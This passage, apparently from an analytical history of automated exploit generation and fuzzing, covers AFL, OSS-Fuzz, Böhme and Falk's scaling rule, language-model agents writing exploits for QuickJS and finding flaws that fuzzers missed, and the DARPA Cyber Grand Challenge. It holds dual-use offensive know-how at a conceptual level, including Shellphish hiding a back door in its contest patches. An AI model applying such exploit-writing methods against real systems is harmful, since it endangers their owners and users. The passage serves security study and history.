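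These corrections matter less than the fact that the price covers computer time but not the researchers' work, and is an average over programs that few attackers would want to break into. Brumley compared the $21 with the $145,000 that one hacker won for three browser exploits at a 2016 contest, or about $48,000 each. But he was comparing a cost with a prize, and in 2013 the group had described programs as large as Internet Explorer as typically beyond Mayhem's reach.

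The study also showed that reporting and fixing bugs could be slow for defenders. By 2014 the team had reported only 1,043 crashes, and Debian had fixed 162 of the bugs. The researchers spent most of their time finding the right developers and disclosing the flaws responsibly.

### Why time to exploit fell

Time to exploit fell, as would be expected if automatic tools had sped up attacks on newly patched flaws. The figures below come from Mandiant, an incident-response company now owned by Google. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives the first three, and Help Net Security gives the last two.

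| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The date of the first attack on a flaw is often uncertain. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's study of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, used the first reported attack with a specific date, so attacks may have begun earlier.

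The average can also fall without any attacker working faster. Suppose attackers use every zero-day 30 days before its patch and every other flaw 30 days after. The average is 0 days if the two groups are equal in size, but −12 days if zero-days make up 70% of the total. In Mandiant's data for 2023, 97 of 138 exploited flaws, or 70%, were zero-days. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, this was one reason the average fell to five days, and quicker attacks after disclosure were another.

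The 63-day average at the start of the series is surprisingly high, given that Metrick and colleagues found that most of the flaws in their sample from roughly the same period were also zero-days. Either a few very late attacks pulled the average up, or Mandiant left zero-days out of that calculation. If Mandiant left them out, much of the drop from 63 to −7 days could come from a change in method.

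The negative averages can't confirm the 2008 forecast, because attackers can't derive an exploit from a patch that doesn't exist yet. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches came out in late July, and three more attacked it afterwards. The later groups might have studied the patches, or might equally have copied the earlier attacks.

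In *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the security vendor Rapid7 instead counts the days from a flaw's publication to its entry in the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. This suggests that attackers are moving faster, but the government could also have shortened the delay by listing flaws more promptly.

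Neither series shows how attackers made their exploits. Mandiant's investigators have the best view of this, and according to Google Cloud's summary of their 2025 cases, they did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". They attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. So attackers got faster, but greater use of zero-days explains at least part of the change, and there is little evidence up to 2025 that automatic exploit generation caused much of it.

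### Forty exploits for one flaw

Heelan took a very different view in January 2026, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He had built agents, programs in which a language model works through a task with tools and repeated attempts, using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He gave them the task of exploiting a zero-day in QuickJS, a small interpreter for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Another of his agents had found the flaw.

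Heelan set six scenarios with different defenses and goals, and the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most scenarios took less than an hour. He limited each run to 30 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 exceeded that limit on the hardest scenario, using 50 million tokens in just over three hours. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other runs in parallel.

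The prices are roughly similar to Mayhem's $21, but the exploits are much harder to write. The hardest scenario included both defenses that AEG had set aside (random addresses and memory that cannot run code) and several others. The agents had no public exploit to copy, so they read the source code, tested ideas in a debugger and learned from failed attempts. This work covers Graham's fourth step, which could take a skilled person several days.

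Heelan cautioned that success against QuickJS doesn't prove that the same agents could attack a browser, because QuickJS has about a tenth or less of the code of the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. Heelan also noted that the agents found no new general way to defeat the defenses. They used known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, but combined them in a new way.

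This experiment did not involve a patch. An attacker who starts from one must also work out which flaw it fixes, but people and comparison tools already did that quickly in 2008. Combining the two steps looks feasible, since a patch gives the attacker information that a zero-day hunter lacks. Defenders may then have as little time as they had with the FreeBSD flaw, though the date of its public exploit code alone doesn't show whether the exploit's author used the patch or a language model.

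### Who was right, and when

Brumley and colleagues were right about what would become possible, but early. In 2008 they wanted people to treat automatic exploit generation from patches as practical, but their tool handled only part of the work. Nearly 18 years later, language models could do the difficult remaining part on a small but real target. Brumley and colleagues also forecast that someone would use a head start to break into most machines before the patch reached them. That forecast has no date and remains open. Heelan saw no sign of such an attack in 2010, and the zero-day attacks of 2025 did not depend on such a head start.

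Graham was right about the tool he was judging, and Heelan was right about AEG and roughly how far the technique would get in the next two years. Heelan's mistake was in his earlier 2009 thesis, which Marius (2010) quoted on Dailydave as saying that a completely automated and general tool was "not, in our opinion, a realistic goal". His agents now write exploits without human help, although he did not test them on browsers, which a general tool would also have to handle.

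Heelan had good reasons for doubting the method he knew, which was solving for exploits. In *PhD Thesis*, a later post about his doctoral research, he explained that it works in some settings with few defenses, such as cheap household devices, but that nobody had a good way to scale it to a web browser. Language models succeeded by a different method. By 2010 Heelan had become more careful and wrote that his criticism was "not to say we won't get there".

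He now forecasts that a group's ability to write exploits and break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can afford rather than how many hackers it employs. He calls this industrialisation. He gives no date beyond "the near future", so the forecast is still open. His case is strong for exploit writing, because an agent can practise on its own copy of the program and check automatically whether an attempt worked. Within a few months Anthropic's model had also written its exploit for FreeBSD's kernel, which was a more serious target than QuickJS, though not as well defended as it could have been.

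Heelan was less sure about the rest of a break-in. An intruder has to search inside the victim's network, where one mistake can alert the defenders and end the operation. Running a company's production systems carries a similar risk, since an agent that deletes the main database can't try again. He therefore suggested watching for companies that successfully sell agents for this work, because the same models could probably navigate a victim's network too.

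## Fuzzing, its contests and its predicted limits, 2013 to 2026

Heelan's forecast assumes that a group that can afford more computing will keep getting more results. For fuzzing, Böhme and Falk (2020) had already found in *Fuzzing* that each additional vulnerability takes exponentially more computing, so even a very rich attacker or defender soon finds few more vulnerabilities for the money. Language models have since found flaws in programs that fuzzers had tested for years. Judging whether those finds contradict Böhme and Falk requires knowing how a modern fuzzer chooses its inputs. The most influential modern fuzzer is AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013 while working at Google.

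### The AFL loop

AFL stands for American Fuzzy Lop, a breed of rabbit. Its manual, Zalewski's *american fuzzy lop*, describes a short loop:

1. Load one or more starting files, called seeds, into a queue.
2. Take the next file from the queue and cut out parts that make no difference to what the program does.
3. Change the file slightly, for example by flipping bits, adding small numbers, or inserting values that often cause trouble, such as 0 and the largest possible integer.
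4. Run the program on the changed file and record which code it reaches.
5. If the program did something new, add the file to the queue. Otherwise discard it. Save any file that causes a crash separately.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, then go back to step 2.

AFL adds a few instructions at each branch, which count the jumps from one block of code to the next in a 64-kilobyte table, rather than recording the program's whole route. Suppose one file takes the program through blocks A, B, C, D and E, and another takes it through A, B, C, A and E. AFL keeps the second file because the jumps from C to A and from A to E are new. AFL also compares how often each jump happens, but only roughly. Zalewski's *Technical Details*, now published by AFL++, the project that took over AFL, lists eight groups of counts: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. AFL therefore doesn't treat a file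 as new if it only makes a loop run 48 times instead of 47.

This rough record lets AFL avoid path explosion. A program with 30 optional steps in a row has about a billion routes but only about 90 jumps, because each step adds one jump into the optional code, one out of it and one past it. AFL discards a file that takes a new route through familiar jumps. It may lose a file that was close to a bug, but for most programs the queue stays between 1,000 and 10,000 files.

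Zalewski tested the idea on GNU `patch`, a program that applies a list of changes to a text file. He started AFL from a dummy text file that wasn't a list of changes.

| What guided the fuzzer | Different jumps reached | Best file it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting file only) | 163 | None |
| Nothing (blind fuzzing) | 265 | The first four bytes of a list of changes |
| New blocks of code | 1,130 | An almost valid list |
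| New jumps | 2,070 | A list with one section |
| New jumps and new counts (AFL) | 2,597 | A list with four sections |

AFL started with no description of the format for a list of changes, but it reproduced much of that format by keeping each file that got a little further into the program. Its advantage over blind fuzzing was smaller when Zalewski turned off the random changes and started from a valid list. AFL then reached 2,040 jumps and found one crash, while blind fuzzing reached 1,409 and found none. These tests show why the loop works better than guessing, although they come from one developer and cover one program.

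### Zalewski against the cleverer tools

Zalewski's earlier fuzzer, Bunny, had a more sophisticated design that also tried to work out how parts of the input affected the program's internal state. He gave it up, and recalls in AFL++'s *Historical Notes* that this design made Bunny complicated and brittle, that every other program needed a tweak or two, and that the results were not much better than brute force.

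AFL's main advantage was speed. Zalewski gave the example of a tool that is ten times more likely to find a bug on each run but runs a hundred times slower, so it finds a tenth as many bugs in the same time. AFL ran most programs at close to their normal speed. It also started the program once and then copied the running process for each test, which typically made fast programs 1.5 to 2 times faster to fuzz. Users had only three settings to adjust, whereas symbolic tools needed much more setup.

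He therefore had a low opinion of symbolic execution, at least as a practical tool. In the manual he calls it and related techniques "extremely promising in experimental settings" but unreliable and slow in practice. He went further in a 2015 blog post, *Symbolic execution in vuln research*, writing that one could see its contribution "only with a magnifying glass". He was "fairly certain that probably around 70%" of the remote code execution vulnerabilities disclosed in the preceding years came from fairly "dumb" fuzzing, and he attributed nearly all the rest to manual work.

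He gave three reasons for distrusting the research. The builders of Mayhem and SAGE had not released their code, so outsiders could not check the results. Most of the thousands of bugs Mayhem found seemed trivial and were in obscure programs. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, several teams had claimed that their tools would have found it, which is much easier to say once everyone knows where the flaw is.

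The criticism of Mayhem was fair, given the Debian figures. The 70% figure is weaker evidence because it is Zalewski's impression rather than a published count, and it covers only disclosed vulnerabilities. Microsoft used SAGE mostly on its own software before release, so many of the bugs it found would never have appeared in a public bug tracker. Zalewski was right about the tools available to outsiders, but he couldn't see how much SAGE, the best symbolic tool, had found.

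He also thought it "fairly unlikely" that symbolic execution could effortlessly match what simple fuzzing had done in FFmpeg, where two Google researchers had found flaws that led to about a thousand fixes. He attached no date to that judgment, but it has held up.

AFL's design owed more to trial and error than to theory. In *Registered Report*, Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues noted that researchers often copied AFL whole and took its internal choices for granted, although many remained untested. Research showed that at least one of these choices, sometimes splicing two files together to make a new one, was counterproductive, so AFL++ now turns it off by default. AFL also does badly when a checksum or encryption protects the whole file, because the program rejects the file after almost any change. Zalewski advised removing the check from the program before testing.

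### OSS-Fuzz, from 150 bugs to 50,000

AFL made it easy for one person to fuzz one program. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) introduced a free service that would continuously fuzz the open-source software that much of the internet depends on. It would run the fuzzers on Google's machines and report the bugs they found to each project's maintainers, who would have 90 days before a bug became public. Google hoped to make fuzzing "a standard part of open source development" and expected "real improvements" in security and stability.

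To join OSS-Fuzz, a project supplies build instructions and one or more fuzz targets, small programs that pass the fuzzer's input to a chosen function. OSS-Fuzz builds the software with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. In one of Google's first examples, FreeType, a library that draws text on over a billion devices, read two bytes outside a block of memory. Such a read often does no visible damage, but the sanitizer reported it a few hours after a programmer introduced the mistake. The maintainer fixed it within a day.

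The service ran about 4 trillion tests a week at launch, and by May 2017 Google reported 10 trillion a day. The later totals come from successive versions of the project's front page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | "several" | 150 | not given |
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| January 2021 | 375 | over 25,000 | not given |
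| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | 8,900 |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | 10,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 13,000 |

The rows are not fully comparable. In January 2021 Google counted the bugs OSS-Fuzz had found, but by February 2023 it was counting those the service had helped to "identify and fix". The total then rose by 8,000 in six months, twice the average monthly rate of the next 21 months, possibly because of new projects or a recount. Even at the slower rate, it grew by nearly 700 bugs a month in OSS-Fuzz's eighth and ninth years.

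Fuzzing the same code is unlikely to keep finding bugs at this rate. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz for at least a year. The detection rate was high at first because many bugs were already in the code when a project joined. Coverage then continued to rise, and the fuzzers were more likely to find bugs when it changed, whether up or down. Coverage can fall when programmers add code that no test reaches yet, so part of this pattern probably comes from changes to the software. Shirai and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzers found. Much of OSS-Fuzz's continuing work is therefore to catch new mistakes early.

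Google was right that fuzzing would spread, though its forecast had no date or threshold, and fuzzing is now "standard" but still not universal. Its forecast of real improvements is harder to judge. Maintainers have fixed tens of thousands of bugs that attackers could otherwise have looked for with the same free tools. But nobody ran an experiment that left half the projects out for comparison, and the totals don't show how many of the vulnerabilities attackers would have exploited.

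### Planted bugs and real ones

As more fuzzers appeared, their builders needed a way to compare them. Tests on ordinary software can't show what share of the bugs a fuzzer finds, because nobody knows how many the software contains. If one fuzzer finds six bugs and another finds four, both may have missed a hundred.

LAVA, which researchers from New York University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Northeastern University presented in 2016, solves this by planting synthetic vulnerabilities. It runs a program on an ordinary file and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code elsewhere that makes the program use a wrong memory address, and usually crash, if those bytes equal a chosen 32-bit number. Ordinary files almost never contain the right number, so the program works as before. For each bug, the researchers have a file that triggers it. Their best-known test set,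 LAVA-M, has more than 2,000 such bugs in four Coreutils programs.

Plain coverage-guided fuzzers almost never guess a 32-bit number, but a fuzzer can observe the comparison as the program runs, read the expected number, and copy it into the input file. In 2019 a fuzzer called Redqueen used this method to find more bugs in the LAVA-M benchmark than the benchmark's makers had listed. It also found 65 new bugs in real software. The LAVA-M score was still misleading as a measure of general bug-finding ability, because the same method worked on nearly every bug in the benchmark.

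The LAVA team also started Rode0day in 2018, a recurring contest with new programs in each round so that teams couldn't prepare for a fixed set. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues reported the most direct test of whether planted bugs resemble real ones in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021). They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs from Rode0day and LAVA-M, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many planted bugs but none of the 50 real bugs from the CVE catalogue that the programs also contained.

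Bundt and colleagues' explanation was that planted bugs lie close to the main route a program takes on ordinary input. LAVA selects locations by tracing such a run, so it can plant bugs only in code that the run reaches. Real bugs survive in code that ordinary use and tests rarely reach. In 2020, Geng and colleagues compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 real vulnerabilities and also found significant differences. These results matter beyond fuzzing because the AI Cyber Challenge also scored teams on planted bugs.

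Comparisons that did not use planted bugs were often unreliable too. Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) and found problems in every evaluation. Fuzzing is random, so the result of a single run may reflect only luck, yet most of the papers did not report repeated runs. They then compared AFL with AFLFast, the improved version by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, a later talk about the work, they used five programs and about 30 runs of 24 hours each, with different starting files. The choice of starting file and the length of the run could change which fuzzer looked better.

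Klees and colleagues also checked how researchers counted bugs. AFL calls a crash unique if it involves a jump that earlier crashes did not, or lacks one that they all had. For `cxxfilt`, a small tool that decodes names in compiled programs, they collected 57,142 crashing files that AFL's rule treated as different and traced them to nine bugs. A researcher who reported "unique crashes" could therefore overstate the number of bugs by a factor of thousands.

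Google launched FuzzBench, a free service for comparing fuzzers, in 2020. Researchers submit a fuzzer, and Google runs it repeatedly on real open-source programs under the same conditions as its rivals. The main score is coverage, which is easier to measure than bugs. The fuzzing competition at SBFT, a yearly workshop on software testing, has used FuzzBench since 2023. Eight fuzzers entered that year, and the organizers ranked them on both coverage and bugs found.

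A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code that it never runs, but coverage is still an imperfect substitute for counting bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the bugs it found. Yet ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree well with ranking them by bugs found. Both can be true because any fuzzer finds more bugs as it reaches more code over the course of a day, but the one that reaches slightly more code than its rivals may not find more bugs than they do.

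So a win in these contests was weak evidence that a fuzzer would find more real bugs than its rivals. The contests were better for testing ideas, such as copying the expected number from a comparison or dropping the splicing step. Fuzzer evaluations improved slowly. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many still did not follow the advice about statistical tests, and that some researchers had obtained CVE entries of doubtful value to make their tools look good.

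### The price of the next bug

Böhme and Falk left aside the question of which fuzzer is best and asked what happens when someone runs the same fuzzer on more machines. They analysed more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs, using AFL and LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer. They proposed two main rules:

- To find the same bugs in half the time, you need twice as many machines.
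- To find a constant number of additional bugs in the same time, you need to multiply the number of machines again and again.

The reason is that some bugs are far easier to hit than others. If a random input triggers a bug with probability p, the chance of having found it after n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This chance stays near zero until n approaches 1/p and then rises quickly towards one. A fuzzer that can run n inputs will therefore find most bugs with p well above 1/n and few with p well below it. Suppose one machine runs 1,000 tests a second, or 86.4 million a day, and each remaining bug is half as likely to be triggered by a given test as the one before. Each doubling of the number of machines then lets the fuzzer find roughly one more bug. If a machine costs a dollar a day, the costs are as follows.

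| Machines | Additional bugs in one day | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $2 |
| 32 | 5 | $32 |
| 1,024 | 10 | $1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | about $1 million |

The twentieth bug alone costs over half a million dollars. But 1,024 machines could repeat the first machine's full day of work in 84 seconds. In Böhme and Falk's data, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose vulnerabilities that took one machine 5 hours 40 minutes.

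The results for 512 machines were calculated by dividing the times from ordinary runs by 512, which assumes that the machines share every useful file instantly. Real machines can't, so they would take longer. In a small trial, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their files improved hardly more than 32 blind ones. An exception in the fuzzer's favor came on libxml2, a library for reading structured text, where AFL's progress unexpectedly sped up after a slow period. A fuzzer that seems to have stalled may therefore still find something new. The pattern also depends on bugs differing in how likely they are to be found, so it would fail if all the remaining ones were equally hard to find or if only one were left.

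Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequences with Google, which was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. In their hypothetical, Google stops finding bugs, runs 100 times as many machines (2.5 million) for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker with 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google, would then find at most about five more. They put the chance of finding even one at about 15% or less for an attacker with twice as many machines as Google.

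That last figure does not seem to follow from their rule. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling. If the bugs turn up independently, the attacker has about a 53% chance of finding at least one. The 15% would be right if the hundredfold increase had found one bug instead of five. The attacker still gets very little for 5 million machines, but a 53% chance is too high for a defender to treat as safe.

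The rule made early, broad fuzzing look worthwhile for defenders. A company that had fuzzed its software heavily and fixed the bugs it found could expect a richer attacker with the same fuzzer to find few more. In software that nobody had fuzzed, anyone could find the easiest bugs at almost no cost. Defenders also had to fix bugs quickly, because rediscovery (a second party finding the same bug independently) is easy for an attacker with many machines. Once a defender's fuzzers had stopped finding bugs, adding machines could not make the software much safer.

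Böhme and Falk described this as a limit on "the same non-deterministic fuzzer", not on finding vulnerabilities in general. They concluded that people needed smarter fuzzers, since even a small increase in the chance of a hit helps as much as adding many machines. They also quoted Cornelius Aschermann, one of Redqueen's builders, who objected that a bug's difficulty is not fixed and that better ways of changing inputs could reduce the work of finding it by orders of magnitude.

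### What language models found in fuzzed code

Language models' first successes at OSS-Fuzz still relied on fuzzers to find the bugs. Maintainers had written too few fuzz targets, so fuzzers could not reach large parts of their code, however many machines Google used. Google had a model write more targets, fix its own compilation errors and sort the resulting crashes. SC Media reported that this extended testing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects, an average of about 1,400 lines per project.

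The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2024 in *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One of them, CVE-2024-9143, had been in OpenSSL for about two decades. OpenSSL had been in OSS-Fuzz for years, but the existing targets did not reach this flaw, so p was effectively zero and adding machines would not have helped. The case is consistent with Böhme and Falk, and it shows that a project can be fuzzed for years while some of its code is never reached.

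The same caution applies to a discovery that Google announced that month. Big Sleep, its system for finding bugs with a language model, found a memory error in a development version of SQLite, a database built into phones and browsers. Google's researchers then ran AFL for 150 hours of processor time without finding the error. But OSS-Fuzz's set-up for SQLite had left out the feature that contained the error.

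The FFmpeg flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2026 is stronger evidence, because people had been fuzzing that program since before Zalewski cited it as an example. The flaw appears only when a video frame has 65,536 slices. AFL sorts counts into groups, which helps to explain why a fuzzer would miss it. A file with 100 slices looks new compared with one that has 20, but all counts from 128 upward fall into the same group, so AFL doesn't register any progress between 200 slices and 65,536. A language model reading the source code can spot the mistake and construct the frame directly, so it can fairly easily find a bug that a fuzzer would very rarely trigger.

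Mozilla had a similar experience with Firefox, which it had fuzzed for many years. In March 2026 it reported that an Anthropic model had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Some of the model's less serious finds were the kind fuzzers usually catch, but it also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

These examples come from people publicizing successes, so they don't show how often models fail where fuzzers succeed. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) gives a better comparison. Groß works at Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious vulnerabilities, and looked at six months of bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google ran two systems on newly added V8 code. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, usually picks up a change within hours. Big Sleep reviews the changes once a day and writes a test to demonstrate each bug.

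| April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports marked as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

Which tool did better depends on the row. Big Sleep's total includes many configuration mistakes with little effect on security, and Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerabilities include duplicates that the reporting system did not detect. The last row is the fairest comparison, and Groß calls the result roughly a tie.

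The overlap between the two systems' findings matters more for Böhme and Falk's rule. Only 25% of the specific bugs that the systems reported were the same. Comparing reported bugs tends to underestimate the overlap, so Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated an overlap of about 60%. On either figure, a large share of the vulnerabilities were within reach of only one method. This suggests that language models are not simply faster fuzzers, which would mostly have found the same bugs sooner.

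The rule therefore still holds for one fuzzer running on more machines. It was wrong to read it as a limit on automated discovery in general, because a different method changes which bugs are rare. Aschermann's objection was right, although his example was a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its input, not a language model. His objection was also hard to get wrong as a forecast, because it gave no date and did not specify the improvement.

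Language models may well face diminishing returns, as fuzzers do. The same mathematics applies to any search that makes repeated random attempts, including a model reading the same code a thousand times. If some flaws are much harder for the model to recognise than others, each additional one will take many more attempts, until a better model or set-up improves the odds. Heelan's industrial exploit builders would then gain more from the newest model than from a larger budget for an old one.

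Fuzzing also remains cheap. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram wrote in *From Finding to Fixing* that continuous scanning with the best models cost too much for most open-source projects and often produced false alarms, while OSS-Fuzz was free and almost never reported a bug that wasn't there. They were announcing a Google product in which fuzzers find flaws, a language model writes repairs, and Google's engineers check the repairs before sending them out. Groß also recommends using both fuzzing and language models. He gives no cost per bug because Google had not tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible.

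## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013 to 2016

Fuzzers and symbolic tools still needed people to direct them, judge the crashes and write the repairs. In 2013 DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, which offered $2 million for the best cyber reasoning system, a machine that finds vulnerabilities, proves them with working exploits and repairs them without human involvement. More than 100 teams registered, and Communications of the ACM put the budget at $55 million.

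DARPA based the contest on capture the flag, in which teams of hackers break into prepared programs and, in some versions, defend their own. The most famous such contest takes place every year at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Each team there runs the same programs on its own server. A team that breaks into a rival's server steals a secret piece of text, the flag, and gives it to the organizers as proof. Mike Walker, the DARPA program manager who launched the challenge, had once been on a team that qualified for the DEF CON contest.

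A qualifying round in June 2015 reduced the field to seven teams. Their machines had to crash about 130 programs and then patch them so they no longer crashed. Shellphish, a hacking team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, started building its machine two and a half weeks before the round. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), the team's account, reports that the machine crashed 42 programs and protected 49, which won the team a place in the final and $750,000. Another team had one of the highest crash counts but failed to qualify because its patches slowed the programs down too much.

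### Seven machines and seven system calls

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA gave each team 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores and cut the servers off from any outside network. The only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs. The teams sat near the stage and could only watch.

Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds in 9 hours 12 minutes, or just under six minutes a round. Some reports give 95 rounds, probably because DARPA numbered them from 0 to 95. In most rounds the machines had 15 programs to attack and defend. DARPA swapped programs in and out, using 82 in all.

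The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA wrote for the contest. It had only seven system calls, the requests that a program can make of its operating system: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, get memory, give memory back and get random numbers. Linux has more than 300. Symbolic tools such as KLEE need a description of each system call that a program uses, so having only seven saved the contestants a lot of tedious work.

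The programs could be complicated, and included text-based games, web servers and design software. The machines got only the compiled code. DARPA modelled some of the flaws on famous ones, including the one behind the Slammer worm.

For each program in each round, a machine's score was:

100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program lost functions or used too much time or memory.
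- Security was 2 if no rival's exploit worked against the program and 1 if one did.
- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the machine's own exploit worked against.

This formula comes from *the only winning move* (2016), a blog post by someone who had played a small part in an early entry. The post reconstructs it from a DARPA brochure and the qualifying rules, because the live broadcast had shown two contradictory formulas. Shellphish later confirmed the formula.

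A perfect machine would score 400 for a program. A machine that did nothing would score 200 if no rival could exploit the program and 100 if one could. Because the formula multiplied the three parts, a patch that stopped the program from working reduced the machine's score for that program to zero.

Patching had two other drawbacks. A machine lost a round's worth of defense points whenever it installed a new version. DARPA also gave every patched program to the rival machines, which could look for a way around the patch or copy it for themselves. Shellphish hid a back door in its patches so that it could break into any rival that installed a copy. It also added an instruction that froze a common tool for analyzing programs. During the final, this instruction also froze the organizers' display system.

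### How Mayhem decided whether to patch

Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, the company that Brumley and former students at Carnegie Mellon had founded to develop their exploit-writing tool. For the contest it had to repair programs as well as attack them, and Brumley describes a loop that ran roughly as follows:

1. Generate tests that record how the original program behaves.
2. Look for bugs with fuzzing and symbolic execution, and try to turn them into exploits.
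3. Build several repaired versions. Some add general defenses to the whole program, and others add a safety check where Mayhem found a particular bug.
4. Replay the tests on each version to see whether it still works and how much slower it is.
5. Choose between the repaired versions and the original.
6. Start again, with more computing for programs that keep producing bugs.

At the fifth step, Mayhem could leave a known bug unpatched. Brumley explains that if a patch slowed the program by more than 5%, keeping the original might be better, unless a rival seemed to be attacking it.

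The scoring formula shows why. Suppose a patch stops every attack but reduces the program's availability by a fraction c, and a rival has probability p of exploiting the unpatched program in a given round. Leaving evaluation aside, the patched program earns 200 × (1 − c) points and the original earns an average of 200 − 100p. The patch is better only if p is greater than 2c. If it reduces availability by 5%, the chance of attack must therefore be more than 10%, before counting the points lost during installation.

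The scores published in *the only winning move* imply that at least one exploit worked in 259 of 1,422 cases (about 18%), counting each program in each round as one case. At that rate, a patch with a small scoring penalty would have raised a machine's score on average. But the machines could exploit only a minority of the programs, so a machine that patched everything lost points mostly to protect programs that no rival could break into. DARPA also kept its exact formula for penalizing slowdowns secret, so the machines had to guess how many points a patch would lose them.

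Brumley's team had expected more from symbolic execution than it delivered alone. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%. These shares count only the method that finally triggered each bug. Symbolic execution often got Mayhem into a promising part of the program, where the fuzzer then took over, so the fuzzer would have found fewer bugs without it. Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, similarly ran AFL on each program and used symbolic execution to get past checks that AFL couldn't pass by guessing.

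### An idle machine would have come third

Mayhem won. The last column compares each machine's score with the 258,500 points that *the only winning move* calculates for a machine that did nothing throughout the contest.

| Machine | Team | Score | Compared with an idle machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
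| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | −10,966 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | −22,252 |

An idle machine would have taken third place and $750,000. This calculation may slightly overstate its score, since some exploits may have failed only because every rival had already patched the program, and the data doesn't record these as successes. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues made the harsher assumption that an exploit, once it appeared, would hit the idle machine in every later round. The machine would still have scored 255,678 points, enough for third.

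This is partly because DARPA deducted points in the final only for flaws that a rival exploited. In the qualifying round, it had also tested the patches against flaws it knew were there. In the final, a program therefore counted as secure if no machine could exploit its planted flaw, and a machine that did nothing got full defense points for it.

Mayhem was close to idle for much of the day. It built its whole lead over the idle machine in the first 30 rounds. Over the remaining 66, it scored 159 fewer points than it would have by doing nothing, because it had begun to receive data too slowly to act on it. According to the blog post, it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds.

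Shellphish patched too much. Before the final, the team had considered patching a program only after finding an exploit for it, because rivals would probably find one too. A few hours before the start, it decided to patch everything because its patches seemed fast and effective. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later calculated that the more selective plan would have scored 271,506 points and won, while never patching would have scored 267,065 and come second. Those figures assume that rivals would have behaved the same way, but they suggest that choosing which programs to leave unpatched mattered more than Shellphish's lead in attack.

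Mechanical Phish exploited 15 different programs, and its nearest rival exploited 11. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) reports that the seven machines together exploited 20. Its introduction gives the total number of programs as 82, but a later page gives 87 "vulnerable challenges" and doesn't explain the difference. Shellphish's account of its machine also gives 82, so that is probably the right total for the final. The machines exploited a little under a quarter of the programs on either count. These are counts of programs, not of planted flaws, and the machines also found some vulnerabilities that the organizers hadn't planted.

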